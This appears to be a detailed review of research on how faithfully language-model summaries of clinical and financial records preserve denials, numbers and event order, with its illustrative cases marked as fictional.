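All these systems label findings without changing the text of the record. If NegEx mislabeled Mrs. Hale's chest pain, the clinic note would still say that she denies it, and anyone who read the note could see the mistake. A summarizer has to decide whether to mention the chest pain and, if so, write a new sentence that keeps the denial. It could recognize the denial and still lose it while merging two sentences. An F1 of 0.98 for labeling therefore does not mean that a model keeps 98% of denials when it summarizes a record.

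Weng's experiment shows how much detecting denied findings differs from summarising, even when the same model does both. The researchers told the large models to remove the denied passages from each report and return the rest unchanged. A separate program then aligned the output with the original and discarded any words the model had added. Invented text therefore did not affect the scores, though it would count as an error in a summary.

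The older work is still useful for checking summaries. Its difficult cases, such as long lists, "no increase" and "not the source of the infection", make good tests. A labeling system can also process both the record and the summary and compare the results. In Mrs. Hale's case, it would label chest pain as absent in the note and present in the summary, and could flag the contradiction.

Such a comparison would raise false alarms if the summary worded a denial differently. Elkin's system recognized "no" and "denies" but missed the negation in "nontender", so the comparison could flag a change from "no tenderness" to "nontender" as a reversal. Machine-written summaries are also a new kind of text for systems developed on clinical notes. Wu's results suggest that a hospital should test a labeling system on summaries before using it to check them.

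## Whether language models keep a denial when they condense

### Reversals in clinical summaries

The most direct way to learn whether a model keeps denials is to have doctors compare its notes with the record. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, did this for 450 notes of primary care consultations. The researchers all worked for Tortus AI, a company with a note-writing product, and were looking for prompts that reduced errors. They ran 18 experiments on 25 transcripts each, nearly all with GPT-4. For each note, two doctors checked every sentence for hallucinations and marked clinically relevant sentences in the transcript that the note left out. A senior clinician settled disagreements.

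Of the 12,999 sentences in the notes, 191 (1.47%) contained a hallucination. The doctors rated 84 of these (44%) as major, meaning the error could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. Asgari and colleagues classed 82 as fabrications and 56 as negations. The other 53 mixed up unrelated topics or gave a cause that nobody had stated. Negations made up 29% of the hallucinations and 0.4% of all sentences, or about one for every eight notes. Asgari and colleagues considered them the most concerning type because they contradicted the consultation and appeared mostly in the plan, which sets out the next steps for colleagues and patients.

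The figure of 56 may undercount negation errors. Asgari and colleagues define a negation as output that "negates a clinically relevant fact". That covers writing "no allergies" for a patient who has one. It less clearly covers the opposite mistake, such as reporting chest pain that Mrs. Hale denied, which a doctor might have marked as a fabrication.

The overall rate of 1.47% also comes from a series of trials with good and bad prompts, not from a finished product. In one experiment, GPT-4 listed the facts in the transcript and then wrote the note from that list. This produced 54 hallucinations, more than a quarter of the total, while one of the best prompts produced three in 25 notes. Another experiment started from a deliberately faulty note, and in a third, clinicians wrote the notes themselves.

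The best prompts told GPT-4 to include all important negations, such as the absence of fever. One of them cut major omissions from 24 to 10 and major hallucinations from 4 to 1, compared with an earlier prompt. That prompt also changed the format of the note and the rules for listing drugs, so it is unclear whether the instruction about negations caused the improvement.

Das, Ahmed and Sakib (2025), in *Hallucinations and Key Information Extraction in Medical Texts*, describe a summary that reversed a denial. They asked open-source models to summarize hospital discharge reports for patients, in plain language and at most 1,000 characters. One report described a man with a fever who received two antibiotics in the emergency department. Staff then monitored him "off antibiotics" for more than 24 hours, and the fever did not return. Falcon, one of the models, wrote that he had received antibiotics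 for 24 hours. A fever that stays away without antibiotics makes a bacterial infection less likely, but Falcon's version loses that evidence because the antibiotics could have kept the fever away. The only negation cue was the word "off", and the earlier antibiotics made the false version plausible.

Das and colleagues also counted contradicted facts in 100 summaries from each of seven other models. They found between 25 and 111 per model, but did not count reversed denials separately. The models were small, with at most 16 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and newer ones have since replaced them.

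Summaries can reverse a finding in either direction. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, reviewers found that one GPT summary reported a negative HINTS exam as positive. This exam is a set of eye-movement tests that helps doctors tell a stroke from an inner-ear problem. Another summary called a pelvic scan normal when it was not. Such errors were rare. The reviewers recorded two wrong examination findings and one wrong scan result, compared with 15 cases in which GPT had guessed at redacted text in the record.

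In *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation*, Nakano and Imura (2026) found no reversals when they applied Asgari's error types to 11 summaries from a commercial service at one hospital in Japan. None of the 19 hallucinations they found were negations, though Asgari's proportions would predict five or six. The type of document may explain the difference. The prompt asked for nine kinds of information, such as the disease name and the patient's physical function, but none called for a list of symptoms the patient denied, so the model probably had few denials to get wrong.

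### Earlier tests of negation

Much of the evidence that language models mishandle negation comes from tests in which they complete a sentence or answer a question. In a 2020 example described in *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* (Rezaei and Blanco, 2025), Kassner and Schütze asked BERT, an early transformer, to fill the blanks in "A beagle is a type of ___" and "A beagle is not a type of ___", and it chose "dog" for both.

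In 2023, Truong and colleagues ran GPT-neo, GPT-3 and InstructGPT through six negation tests. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) reports that the models often ignored negating words and failed to reason about negated statements. Larger models did no better than small ones or did worse, and only training models to follow instructions eased this pattern. Chatbots now routinely receive such training, so the finding about model size is mainly of historical interest.

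NeQA, another test from 2023, uses multiple-choice questions that contain a negation. Tan and Blanco (2026), in *Not all Negation Cues are Equal*, still use it for small models. They point out that efforts to improve how models handle negation have focused on "not", "n't" and "never", although English has more than 200 negation cues, including "unable", "no longer" and "rather than". When they gave small models extra training on different types of cue, training on words with a negative prefix or suffix helped most, and training on single words such as "not" generally helped least. Clinical notes also contain many forms of denial, such as "afebrile" and "off antibiotics", so a model that handles "not" well may still miss others.

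CondaQA, a test from 2022, is closer to summarizing because the answers depend on a passage given to the model. It uses 1,289 passages from Wikipedia, each with a negated statement. Crowd workers rewrote every passage three times, once to paraphrase the negation, once to change what it applies to, and once to remove it. A model that overlooks the negation will tend to give the same answer for every version, which is wrong for some of them. In the results that Rezaei and Blanco reproduce, a system with 3 billion parameters answered 73.3% of the questions correctly, but it answered correctly for all versions of a passage only 42.2% of the time.

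### Current models still repeat the negated answer

Yoon, Lim and colleagues reported in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (October 2026) that recent models often answer negated questions as if the negation were not there. They separately asked each model a question and its negated version, such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" If the model answered the first correctly, they checked whether its answer to the second was different. Models often answered "Madrid" to both, although any other city would have been a correct answer to the second.

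| Model | Repeated the original answer |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 60.9% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 54.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.0% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 47.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.4% |

The figures are averages over six sets of questions about facts, logic and images, or four sets for Llama and OLMo, which cannot process images. Among the Gemma models, the larger ones repeated themselves less, which was not true of the models of 2023. All eight models were more likely to repeat an answer if it was the one they gave most often to negated questions. The open models also repeated their original answer more often when they had been more confident of it.

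However, few people would ask questions like "What is not the capital of Spain?", and a model trained to be helpful may answer the more sensible question that the user probably meant. Some of the repeated answers may have arisen this way, and not from a failure to process the word "not". Yoon and colleagues checked that their negated questions were grammatical and unambiguous, but this does not rule out that explanation.

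The wording of a negation also affects how accurately models answer. Hasan and colleagues gave 29 models short statements about what is probable or possible and asked yes-or-no questions about what followed. Some questions used a negative prefix ("Is it incorrect that...?") and others used "not" ("Is it not correct that...?"). Accuracy on questions with the same meaning differed by up to 64 percentage points. Part of this gap may again come from everyday usage, since people who ask "Is it not correct that...?" often expect the answer "yes", as Hasan's group acknowledge.

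### How models process "not"

A model can respond to a negation internally and still give the wrong answer. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) showed this with 648 pairs of prompts that differed only in a negating word. For example, a model should continue "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" with a word such as "mammal", but without the "not", "frog" would be right.

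For each word that could come next, a model computes a score called a logit, and a higher logit means a more probable word. Zhou and colleagues measured the difference between two candidates:

Δ(P; a, b) = ℓ_P(a) − ℓ_P(b)

Here ℓ_P(a) is the logit of word *a* after prompt *P*. A model gets the negated prompt right if Δ(P; mammal, frog) is above zero. It is sensitive to the negation if the difference is larger with "not" than without it, even if it stays below zero. Suppose the logit of "frog" is five points higher than that of "mammal" without "not" and one point higher with it. Adding "not" has a large effect, but "frog" still has the higher logit.

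Zhou and colleagues tested versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Qwen3, Gemma 2, Mistral v0.1 and OLMo 2. The models were sensitive to the negation in 95% to 98% of pairs, but they preferred the right word for only 45% to 58% of the negated prompts, compared with 92% to 97% of the prompts without negation.

The later layers of the models caused many of these errors. In each layer of a transformer, components called attention heads move information between positions in the text. Zhou and colleagues blocked this movement from a chosen layer onward, so that the last word of the prompt could draw only on itself and on an uninformative marker at the start. Accuracy on negated prompts rose from 50.5% to 67.8% for Llama and from 45.2% to 65.9% for Mistral, and all six models reached between 64% and 69%. The late attention heads had been promoting words associated with "amphibian", such as "frog", regardless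 of the "not".

These gains are slightly inflated, because Zhou and colleagues report the layer that worked best for each model. About a third of the answers were still wrong, so the shortcut explains only part of the problem.

Zhou and colleagues then examined how Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B process negation when they do it correctly. Given a prompt that asks for a state of matter that is "not gas", a model could raise the scores of "solid", "liquid" and "gas" together and then lower the score of "gas", which they call suppression. It could instead combine "not" and "gas" into a single internal representation that directly favors "solid" and "liquid", which they call construction. They found both mechanisms, with construction contributing more. Attention first carries "not" to the position of "gas". Attention heads in the middle layers then carry the combined meaning to the end of the prompt,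 where later components strengthen the right answers.

Yoon and colleagues found a larger role for suppression. In their account, "not" reduces attention to "Spain", so the model retrieves "Madrid" less strongly. Other attention heads attend more to "the capital of", which keeps the answer a city, and certain neurons promote a favored alternative such as "Paris". If the support for "Madrid" is too strong, the suppression fails and the model still answers "Madrid". The two studies' findings may differ because their prompts did. "Not gas" leaves a few natural alternatives that a model can represent, whereas "not the capital of Spain" leaves almost every city in the world.

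### From answering questions to condensing a record

The failure rates from question answering greatly overstate the risk that a summary will reverse a denial. Suppose each of Asgari's 450 notes had to restate three denials, a modest number for a consultation. If models reversed denials at the lowest rate at which they repeated answers in Yoon's test, 37%, the notes would have contained about 500 reversals. Asgari's doctors found only 191 hallucinations of all kinds, in notes written mostly by a model from 2023.

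The likely reason is that the tasks differ. In Yoon's test, a model has to reject an answer it has learned well and find another, whereas a summarizer can copy the words "denies chest pain" from its input. The shortcut that Zhou's group found is also less harmful here, because a word associated with the negated idea often belongs in the summary, as "chest pain" does after "denies".

Yoon's results may still indicate which denials are most at risk. If models often fail to override a strong expectation, they should lose a denial more often when it goes against the usual pattern, such as "no chest pain" in a patient with a heart attack. The Falcon error fits this idea, since hospital patients with fever often receive antibiotics. But it is a single case, and none of these studies tested the idea on summaries.

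Summarizing also creates risks that question-answering tests do not measure. Suppose that a note says: "She denies chest pain, palpitations and breathlessness, has not fainted, and has some ankle swelling." A model could handle it in several ways:

| Action | Summary | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Copy | "Denies chest pain, palpitations and breathlessness. No fainting. Some ankle swelling." | Faithful |
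| Merge | "Denies chest pain, palpitations, breathlessness, fainting and ankle swelling." | Negation error: the swelling becomes absent |
| Shorten | "No symptoms of heart disease." | Negation error: ankle swelling can be such a symptom |
| Drop | "Some ankle swelling." | Omission of every denial |
| Add | "Denies chest pain, palpitations, breathlessness and fever. No fainting. Some ankle swelling." | Extrinsic error: the note does not mention fever |

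The merged version extends the scope of "denies" too far, much as NegEx did with "no cyanosis and positive edema".

Dropped denials may be more common than reversed ones, although the evidence is indirect. In *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs*, Liu, Soni and Nguyen (2026) had three small models rephrase hospital notes. The results were noticeably shorter than the originals, although the task was not to summarize. For a small sample, the researchers used Gemini 2.5 to split the original and rewritten notes into single facts and compare them. When the notes were longer than 2,000 words, 90% of the facts in Llama 3.1's versions agreed with the originals, but Llama kept only 31% of the original facts. Mistral kept 72%. When Llama rewrote notes in pieces of about 150 words, it kept 79% of the facts, but agreement fell to 87%, partly because it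 often lacked the context. The study did not count denials separately, so they may have survived better or worse than other facts.

When a summary leaves out a denial, the reader cannot tell whether anyone asked the question. If a summary of a medical visit does not mention fainting, the patient may have denied it, or the doctor may never have asked. The next doctor can ask again, but someone who reviews the case years later usually cannot.

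A model asked for more denials may treat a symptom that nobody mentioned as one that the patient denied. *NSIDDx* (2026) describes a system that uses a language model to extract symptoms and then suggests diagnoses. In one case of sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, the system recorded seven symptoms as absent, but the language model had inferred six of those absences without an explicit denial. These supposed absences counted against the correct diagnosis. Asgari guarded against this by prompting GPT-4 to write "not mentioned" when the transcript gave no information.

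Even a denial that the language model extracts correctly can be lost later. *NSIDDx* reports 26 cases in which the system matched an explicit denial to a standard medical term for a finding, as if the patient had it. "Denied: hemoptysis" (coughing up blood) became "hemoptysis", and "denied: pain" became "pain insensitivity", an inability to feel pain. The system then counted each one as evidence for a diagnosis. A hospital that passes summaries to other software would also need to check for reversals at that step.

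## Whether summaries keep numbers and what they refer to

A summary can misstate a quantity's value, its unit if it has one, or what it measures. A model can also introduce errors when it rounds or combines figures. The examples in this table are fictional.

| Error | Record | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Changed value | "Her temperature was 37.9 °C" | "Her temperature was 39.7 °C" |
| Changed unit | "Levothyroxine 50 micrograms daily" | "Levothyroxine 50 mg daily" |
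| Correct number, wrong thing | "Amlodipine 10 mg and atorvastatin 40 mg" | "Amlodipine 40 mg and atorvastatin 10 mg" |
| Bad rounding | "Sales fell by 2.4%" | "Sales fell by about 3%" |
| Bad arithmetic | "Born in May 1957", in a note from March 2026 | "Aged 69" (68 is right) |
| Raised grade | "Moderate knee pain" | "Severe knee pain" |

If a summary changes milligrams to grams, the dose becomes a thousand times larger while the digits stay the same. In *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation*, reviewers found that physicians had also confused milligrams with grams in their own ward-round records.

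Company reports often give revenue for one division in a table that looks much like the table for the whole company, so it is easy to attach a correct number to the wrong thing. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) notes that both human annotators and models easily confuse the two.

A single word can change what a number refers to. In *Reducing Quantity Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, Zhao, Cohen and Webber (2020) cite a news article about an insurance tax that was due to rise from 6% to 9.5%. A summarization system wrote that car insurance premiums would rise by 9.5%. Three volunteers compared this with a version that had "by 9%", and all three chose "by 9.5%" as more faithful because the figure was in the article.

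When a summary raises a severity grade, as in the earlier example of "moderate" aortic stenosis becoming "severe", the change often involves no digits, so a program that only compares numbers will miss it.

### HERMAN and the summarizers of its time

Zhao and colleagues built HERMAN, a program that checks the quantities in summaries written by other systems. They trained it on BBC articles, each with a one-sentence summary by a journalist:

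1. Software marked the dates, percentages, sums of money and other quantities in the article and the summary.
2. The researchers labeled the journalist's summary "verified".
3. They made an "unverified" copy by replacing its quantities with others of the same type from the article, such as one date with another.

HERMAN learned to tell the two versions apart and mark the false quantities. These came from the article itself, so HERMAN could not detect them just by checking whether each number appeared there. It classified about 80% of test summaries correctly.

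Zhao's group then used HERMAN to choose among summaries. The summarizers of the time drafted several candidates and normally output the most probable one. HERMAN scored every candidate and ranked the one with the best-supported quantities first. It could not correct a number, so it did not help when every candidate had wrong quantities.

In a small test, three volunteers compared HERMAN's choice with the summarizer's original choice in 37 cases where the two differed mainly in one quantity. In 21 cases, at least two volunteers thought both summaries were equally unfaithful. All three preferred the same summary in 19 cases, choosing HERMAN's in 12 and the original in seven. That difference could easily be due to chance.

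The training data was also flawed because each summary was the opening sentence of the news story, where journalists often put facts that they did not repeat. Although 55% of the articles and summaries contained a quantity, fewer than 16% of the test summaries had one that also appeared in the article. Many of the "verified" numbers therefore could not be verified from the article, and HERMAN may have partly learned to prefer numbers that were not in it. The same data also trained summarizers to write such numbers.

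Medical summaries created a similar problem. Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries*, had two medical students compare 100 summaries that doctors had written for patients with the section of the hospital record that a model would receive. The students found 286 statements that the section did not support. The doctors may have known these facts from elsewhere, but a model trained on their summaries learns to add details without a source. After such training, Llama 2 generated an instruction for a patient to increase metformin, a diabetes drug, to 1000 mg twice a day, although the record gave no dose. When the researchers removed the unsupported statements from the training examples, Llama 2's hallucinations of all kinds fell from 2.60 to 1.55 per summary.

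White (2022), in *Probing of Quantitative Values in Abstractive Summarization Models*, looked for a cause inside the models. The summarizers of that period had an encoder, which turned the source text into vectors (lists of numbers), and a decoder, which wrote the summary from them. White left the encoders of eight summarizers unchanged and trained small networks to recover quantities from their vectors. The six tasks included converting "10.3%" to 0.103, naming the unit in "14.3 hours", adding two numbers, and finding both ends of a range. If a network could not recover a quantity, the decoder might struggle to recover it too.

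On percentages up to 99.9, four of the eight encoders led to larger errors than random vectors did. Most encoders preserved units almost perfectly, but one version of BART, a widely used summarizer, did so only for small values. With that version, the network predicted the right unit 99.1% of the time when values went up to 99.9, but 44.3% of the time when they went up to 999.9.

It is unclear how far these results apply to summaries. The network that named units was right 99.5% of the time with random vectors, so a high score does not show that an encoder represents units well. A summarizer may also be able to copy "10.3%" without representing how large it is. White did not test whether the encoders with the worst scores led to more wrong numbers in summaries.

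### Matching numbers with the Quantity Hallucination Index

Checking a summary by searching the record for each of its numbers can wrongly reject correct ones, because the same quantity can be written in many forms. In *Same Quantity, Different Answer* (2026), Mistral Small 4 gave 1,000 answers in scientific notation, and the checking program accepted only 0.5% of them. After the researchers rewrote forms such as "1.494 x 10^4 liters" so that the program could read them, 99.6% were correct.

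Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2026), in *CHI*, propose a more flexible check, the Quantity Hallucination Index (QHI). It compares the numbers in a machine-written summary with those in the source and in a reference summary written by a person. Two numbers match if they meet any of four rules:

- **Exact:** the values are the same after differences in format are removed, so "2,500" matches "2.5K".
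- **Within 5%:** the values are close enough for one to be a rounded form of the other.
- **Derived:** arithmetic on numbers in the source gives the number in the summary.
- **Calendar-aware:** two expressions refer to the same date, such as "last Tuesday" and the date of that day.

Suppose a report published on Friday, March 6, 2026 reads: "The clinic saw 2,487 patients in January and 3,013 in February. It closed on Tuesday because of a flood." The rules would treat parts of a summary as follows:

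| Summary | Source | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "2487 patients in January" | 2,487 | Exact match |
| "About 3,000 in February" | 3,013 | Match within 5% (0.4% lower) |
| "5,500 in the two months" | 2,487 + 3,013 | Derived match |
| "Closed on March 3" | "Tuesday", three days before publication | Calendar match |
| "6,400 in the two months" | None | No match |

The 5% rule works for attendance figures but is too loose for drug doses. A doctor chooses an exact dose, so a summarizer has no reason to approximate it. If a doctor orders 60 units of insulin and a model writes 62, the two numbers still match under the rule.

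A percentage tolerance also gives odd results on scales with an arbitrary zero. If a model changes a normal temperature of 37.0 °C to a fever of 39.0 °C, the difference is 5.4% and the numbers do not count as a match. In Fahrenheit, the same change is from 98.6 to 102.2, a difference of 3.7%, so the numbers count as a match.

Under the derived rule, a wrong figure could match by chance in a document with many numbers. The financial articles in Katwe's study contained 11 numbers on average. If the rule allows a program to add or subtract any two of them, 11 numbers give 55 sums and 55 differences that a wrong figure might match.

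For checking records, the most serious weakness of Katwe and colleagues' method is that it treats each number as either in the source or not. Their software identifies what each number describes, but uses this only to choose between several possible matches. In the faulty summary of Mrs. Hale's visit, the numbers in "amlodipine 40 mg" and "atorvastatin 10 mg" each have one match in the record, so the software would accept both doses. HERMAN was trained on exactly this kind of error.

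Requiring the descriptions to match as well would catch the swapped doses. But the software would then reject correct summaries unless it could recognize that "amlodipine" and "her blood pressure tablet" can mean the same thing.

The rules also do not compare units. Katwe and colleagues leave unit conversion to future work, so "0.5 g" would not match "500 mg" even though the doses are equal.

### From matches to a score

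QHI combines the matches into one score, which is meant to be higher for more faithful summaries:

QHI = (e^P + e^E) / (e^P + e^E + e^N + e^O + e^L)

Each letter in the exponents stands for a value between 0 and 1. *P* measures how much the summary's numbers overlap with those in the reference summary, and *E* measures the overlap between the summary, the reference and the source. Both raise the score. *N* is the share of the summary's numbers that appear in neither the source nor the reference. *O* is meant to capture numbers that the summary takes from the source but the reference leaves out, and *L* is meant to capture numbers that the summary omits.

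However, the formula for *O* counts every number that the summary shares with the source, so agreeing with the source partly lowers a summary's score. If the source, the reference and the summary all contain exactly the same numbers, the QHI is only about 0.50. The highest possible QHI is about 0.64, yet Katwe and colleagues describe a summary with a QHI of 0.95. Their worked cases therefore cannot have come from the formula as published.

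Another problem with using a reference summary is that matching a number in the reference raises the score even when the source does not support that number. Most clinic notes and meeting transcripts also have no human-written summary to serve as a reference.

Katwe's group combine QHI with similar scores for names and relations into a Composite Hallucination Index (CHI). CHI is the harmonic mean of these scores, an average that one low score pulls down sharply. The relation score compares who did what to whom, so it might count "Mrs. Hale takes amlodipine" as correct regardless of the dose.

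To test the indexes, Katwe and colleagues compared them with human ratings of 1,600 news summaries by 16 older systems, including versions of BART and T5. The table shows the correlations between the systems' average index scores and their average human ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

| Human rating | QHI | CHI |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency with the article | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| Relevance | 0.47 | 0.70 |
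| Average of all four ratings | 0.39 | 0.66 |

QHI has almost no correlation with consistency, the rating closest to faithfulness (0.08 for individual summaries). This may partly be because the summaries contained few errors to find, since 82% had the highest possible consistency rating. Even so, the results give little reason to rely on QHI for checking a single summary, and they do not show how it would perform on summaries by current models.

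### What recent models get wrong

Williams (2026), in *Faithful by Design*, studied summaries of clinical trials, which depend heavily on numbers. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each summarized 200 trials for doctors, patients and health insurers. One annotator scored 51 of the 1,800 summaries on six qualities, giving each quality a 1 for a clear violation, 2 for a minor fault or 3 for full faithfulness.

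The average score for factual accuracy, which covered numerical results such as percentages and effect sizes, was 2.29. Williams does not report how many of the 51 summaries had faults in their numerical results, but the average implies that between a third and 70% did. The lower figure, about 18 summaries, assumes every fault was serious, and the higher, about 36, assumes every fault was minor.

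The models did better on statistical integrity, averaging 2.73. This score covered whether they correctly conveyed statistical significance and confidence intervals, the ranges that show how uncertain a result is. They did worst on claims that went beyond the trial data. All these figures are rough because they come from one annotator and 51 summaries. The figures also do not show whether the models changed values or attached correct values to the wrong outcome. The three models are no longer among the strongest.

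In the study of ward-round records, GPT-5.1 made 0.62 inaccuracies per record and DeepSeek-V3.2 made 0.68, compared with 0.42 for physicians. These inaccuracies included wrong dates and laboratory values attributed to the wrong test or patient, but also errors unrelated to quantities, such as a diagnosis in the wrong list. In several cases, DeepSeek rated a poisoning one point too high on a severity scale.

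In *Automated generation of discharge summaries*, Ganzinger, Kunz and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3 write discharge summaries from structured data on 25 patients who had pancreatic surgery in Germany. The data included each patient's date of birth but not their age, and Llama gave the wrong age in a third of the summaries, sometimes by several years. It could subtract one date from another correctly when that was its only task. When the researchers put the discharge date in the prompt, its errors shrank to a year at most. They recommend calculating the age beforehand and including it in the data.

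Half of the summaries also gave the wrong date for the patient's first visit. The data did not contain that date, so Llama used the date of first diagnosis. When the researchers supplied the date of the first visit, Llama used it correctly. This suggests that a model may attach a real number to the wrong thing because the summary needs a figure that is missing from the record.

In ten cases, Llama described a normal number of daily bowel movements as abnormal. The data included the count but not the researchers' rule that one to three a day is normal.

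In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) tried to provoke mix-ups in newer models by using a language model to write 200 financial passages full of nearly identical company names and similar figures. Four models, including GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, summarized each passage ten times. A common way to look for errors is to check whether repeated answers disagree, but in 99% of the cases with a hallucination, the software comparing the ten summaries classified them all as having the same meaning.

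The models may have repeated the same mistake each time. But the software grouped summaries by overall similarity, which changing one figure in a paragraph barely affects. A finer measure of the differences between the ten summaries identified GPT-5.4's hallucinations better, with a score of 0.75, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. At least some of the summaries must therefore have differed in ways the grouping missed. Pawar and colleagues do not report how many of the hallucinations involved numbers.

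None of these studies divides the number of quantity errors by the number of chances to make one, so different kinds of documents are hard to compare. Katwe and colleagues found that quantities accounted for 39% of errors in financial summaries and 19% in news summaries, but the financial articles contained more than three times as many numbers. The researchers had also deliberately inserted false numbers into some of the summaries, so the percentages do not show how often models make such errors.

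Some summaries contain too few numbers. In *Comparing Open-Source and Commercial LLMs for Domain-Specific Analysis and Reporting* (2025), two finance experts reviewed summaries by GPT-4o and a locally run model. They found that the summaries credited some changes to the wrong region, and complained that a lack of numbers made it hard to judge how large the changes were.

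## Whether summaries keep events in order

A summary can have every name and number right but put events in the wrong order. Readers need the correct order to work out what caused what. For example, Mrs. Hale's new drug could have caused her dizziness only if she started taking it before the dizziness began.

### Why order is easily lost

Records often describe events out of order. A doctor may begin with the reason for admission, go back twenty years into the patient's history, and then return to the first day of the stay. Zhang, Ishfaq and colleagues (2026), in *CliniCIRCA*, note that hospital discharge summaries repeat events, present them out of sequence, and often link them only through context or relative time expressions.

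A relative date such as "two days later" depends on the sentence before it. Suppose a record reads: "She had surgery on May 3. A nurse checked the wound on May 6. Two days later she developed a fever." The fever began on May 8. If a summarizer drops the routine wound check and writes "She had surgery on May 3. Two days later she developed a fever", the fever moves to May 5. If the patient started a new drug on May 7, the fever now seems to come before the drug, and a reader would not think of a drug reaction.

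Copying creates a similar problem, because staff often paste text from an earlier note into a new one. If a doctor copies "started antibiotics yesterday" from Monday's note into Thursday's, the later note puts the start of treatment on Wednesday instead of Sunday. A model that receives both notes then has two start dates in its input, and a summary that gives either one will contradict one of the notes.

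Condensing a text also removes the small words that show the order of events, such as "until", "by then" and "had". These words don't change what a sentence is about, so they are easy to cut.

### True sentences in a false order

The following accident report is fictional.

> The forklift hit the shelving at 2:15 p.m. Mr. Dunn had reported a fault in its brakes that morning. The supervisor took it out of service at 2:30.

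A model might shorten it like this:

> The forklift hit the shelving. Mr. Dunn reported a fault in its brakes. The supervisor took it out of service.

Each sentence is true. But readers normally assume that sentences about the past follow the order of events, so they will think Mr. Dunn reported the brakes after the collision. In fact, he had warned the company hours before the collision, which could decide who is liable.

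The summary keeps the sentences in their original order but gets the sequence of events wrong because it cuts "had" and "that morning", which showed that the second sentence described an earlier event than the first. A checker that compares the summary with the record one sentence at a time would miss the error, because the record supports each of the three sentences and contradicts only the sequence they imply. Keeping "that morning" or moving Mr. Dunn's report to the beginning would prevent the error.

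### Ordering remembered events

Some of the clearest measurements of how models handle time order come from a test that uses no documents. In *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?*, Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman (2025) gave GPT-4.1 shuffled lists of twentieth-century events to sort from earliest to latest. They were interested in the question because of finance, where analysts who test whether a model could have predicted past stock prices sometimes tell it to use only information from before a certain date. This can work only if the model knows the order of events.

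The researchers first asked GPT-4.1 for the year of each event and removed the events it got wrong. They then drew 100 events from the rest, one for each year of the century. Wrong dates were therefore unlikely to explain any mistakes in the sorted lists.

They scored the lists in two ways. The exact match rate is the share of lists with every event in the right place. Kendall's tau gives credit for partly correct lists by looking at every possible pair of events:

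τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

Here *C* is the number of pairs in the right order and *D* is the number in the wrong order. A perfect list scores 1, a fully reversed list scores −1, and random lists average 0. Suppose the true order is P, Q, R, S, T and a model answers P, R, Q, S, T. Five events form ten pairs, and only the pair Q and R is wrong, so tau is (9 − 1) / 10 = 0.8. An exact-match score would treat this list the same as one that moves P to the end, but the second list has four wrong pairs, so its tau is 0.2.

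The table shows GPT-4.1's results over 20 trials for each length. The last column is calculated from the average tau.

| Events in the list | Exact match | Average tau | Pairs in the list | Average number of wrong pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 1.00 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 45% | 0.88 | 10 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.88 | 45 | 3 |
| 20 | 0% | 0.87 | 190 | 12 |
| 50 | 0% | 0.81 | 1,225 | 116 |
| 100 | 0% | 0.66 | 4,950 | 840 |

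GPT-4.1 put about 6% of pairs in the wrong order in lists of 5 to 20 events, regardless of length. But a list of 20 contains 19 times as many pairs as a list of five, so the same error rate left no list of 20 fully correct. Most of the lists of five that contained errors had just one pair reversed. The perfect score for two events may also have been partly luck, since a model that gets 6% of pairs wrong would still order 20 such lists correctly in a row almost three times in ten.

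Spacing the events further apart helped only slightly. When most of them were 50 to 200 years apart, GPT-4.1 correctly sorted 55% of the lists of five events, 20% of the lists of ten, and none of the lists of 15 or more.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, did much better on a related task. Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman asked several models to sort between 2 and 43 US presidents. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with "extended thinking" on made no mistakes at any length, and neither did GPT-5 at medium or high reasoning effort. With extended thinking off, Claude did no better than GPT-4.1, and GPT-5 at minimal effort was about as weak. Because these were the same models with different settings, the extra reasoning probably caused the improvement.

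However, the researchers did not give the reasoning models the lists of twentieth-century events. The order of the presidents is famous, and a model can recite it. In the one reasoning trace the study discusses, Claude went through the presidents' terms and marked the names that were not on its list. That method would not work for the events of a hospital stay, because a model has no memorized sequence of them.

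GPT-4.1 also added presidents who were not on the list in 64 of 200 trials, apparently because it slipped into reciting the full sequence. A summarizer could similarly describe the usual course of an illness when the patient's own course was different, but the study did not test this.

All these tests ask a model to order events from memory, so the scores do not show how often summaries get the order wrong. Summarizing a record may be easier, because the text often gives dates and a model can keep much of the original order without sorting anything. It may also be harder, because a model has to work out from context when undated events happened and decide which events to include. GPT-4.1 chose the wrong set in all 100 attempts when asked to pick out the presidents born in Ohio or Virginia and then sort them. GPT-5 at medium or high reasoning effort did both steps perfectly.

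### Dating the events in hospital records

Zhang and colleagues tested the task on real records. They used 52 discharge summaries from a Boston hospital, all for patients with at least one mental health diagnosis. Gemini 2.5 Pro processed each one in three steps:

1. It split the document into single events, such as one symptom, drug or decision.
2. It gave each event a date or a range of dates and marked it as exact or approximate. Events from before the admission with no known date got the label "pre-admission", and events that it could not place at all got "indeterminate".
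3. It wrote a summary with the events grouped by date.

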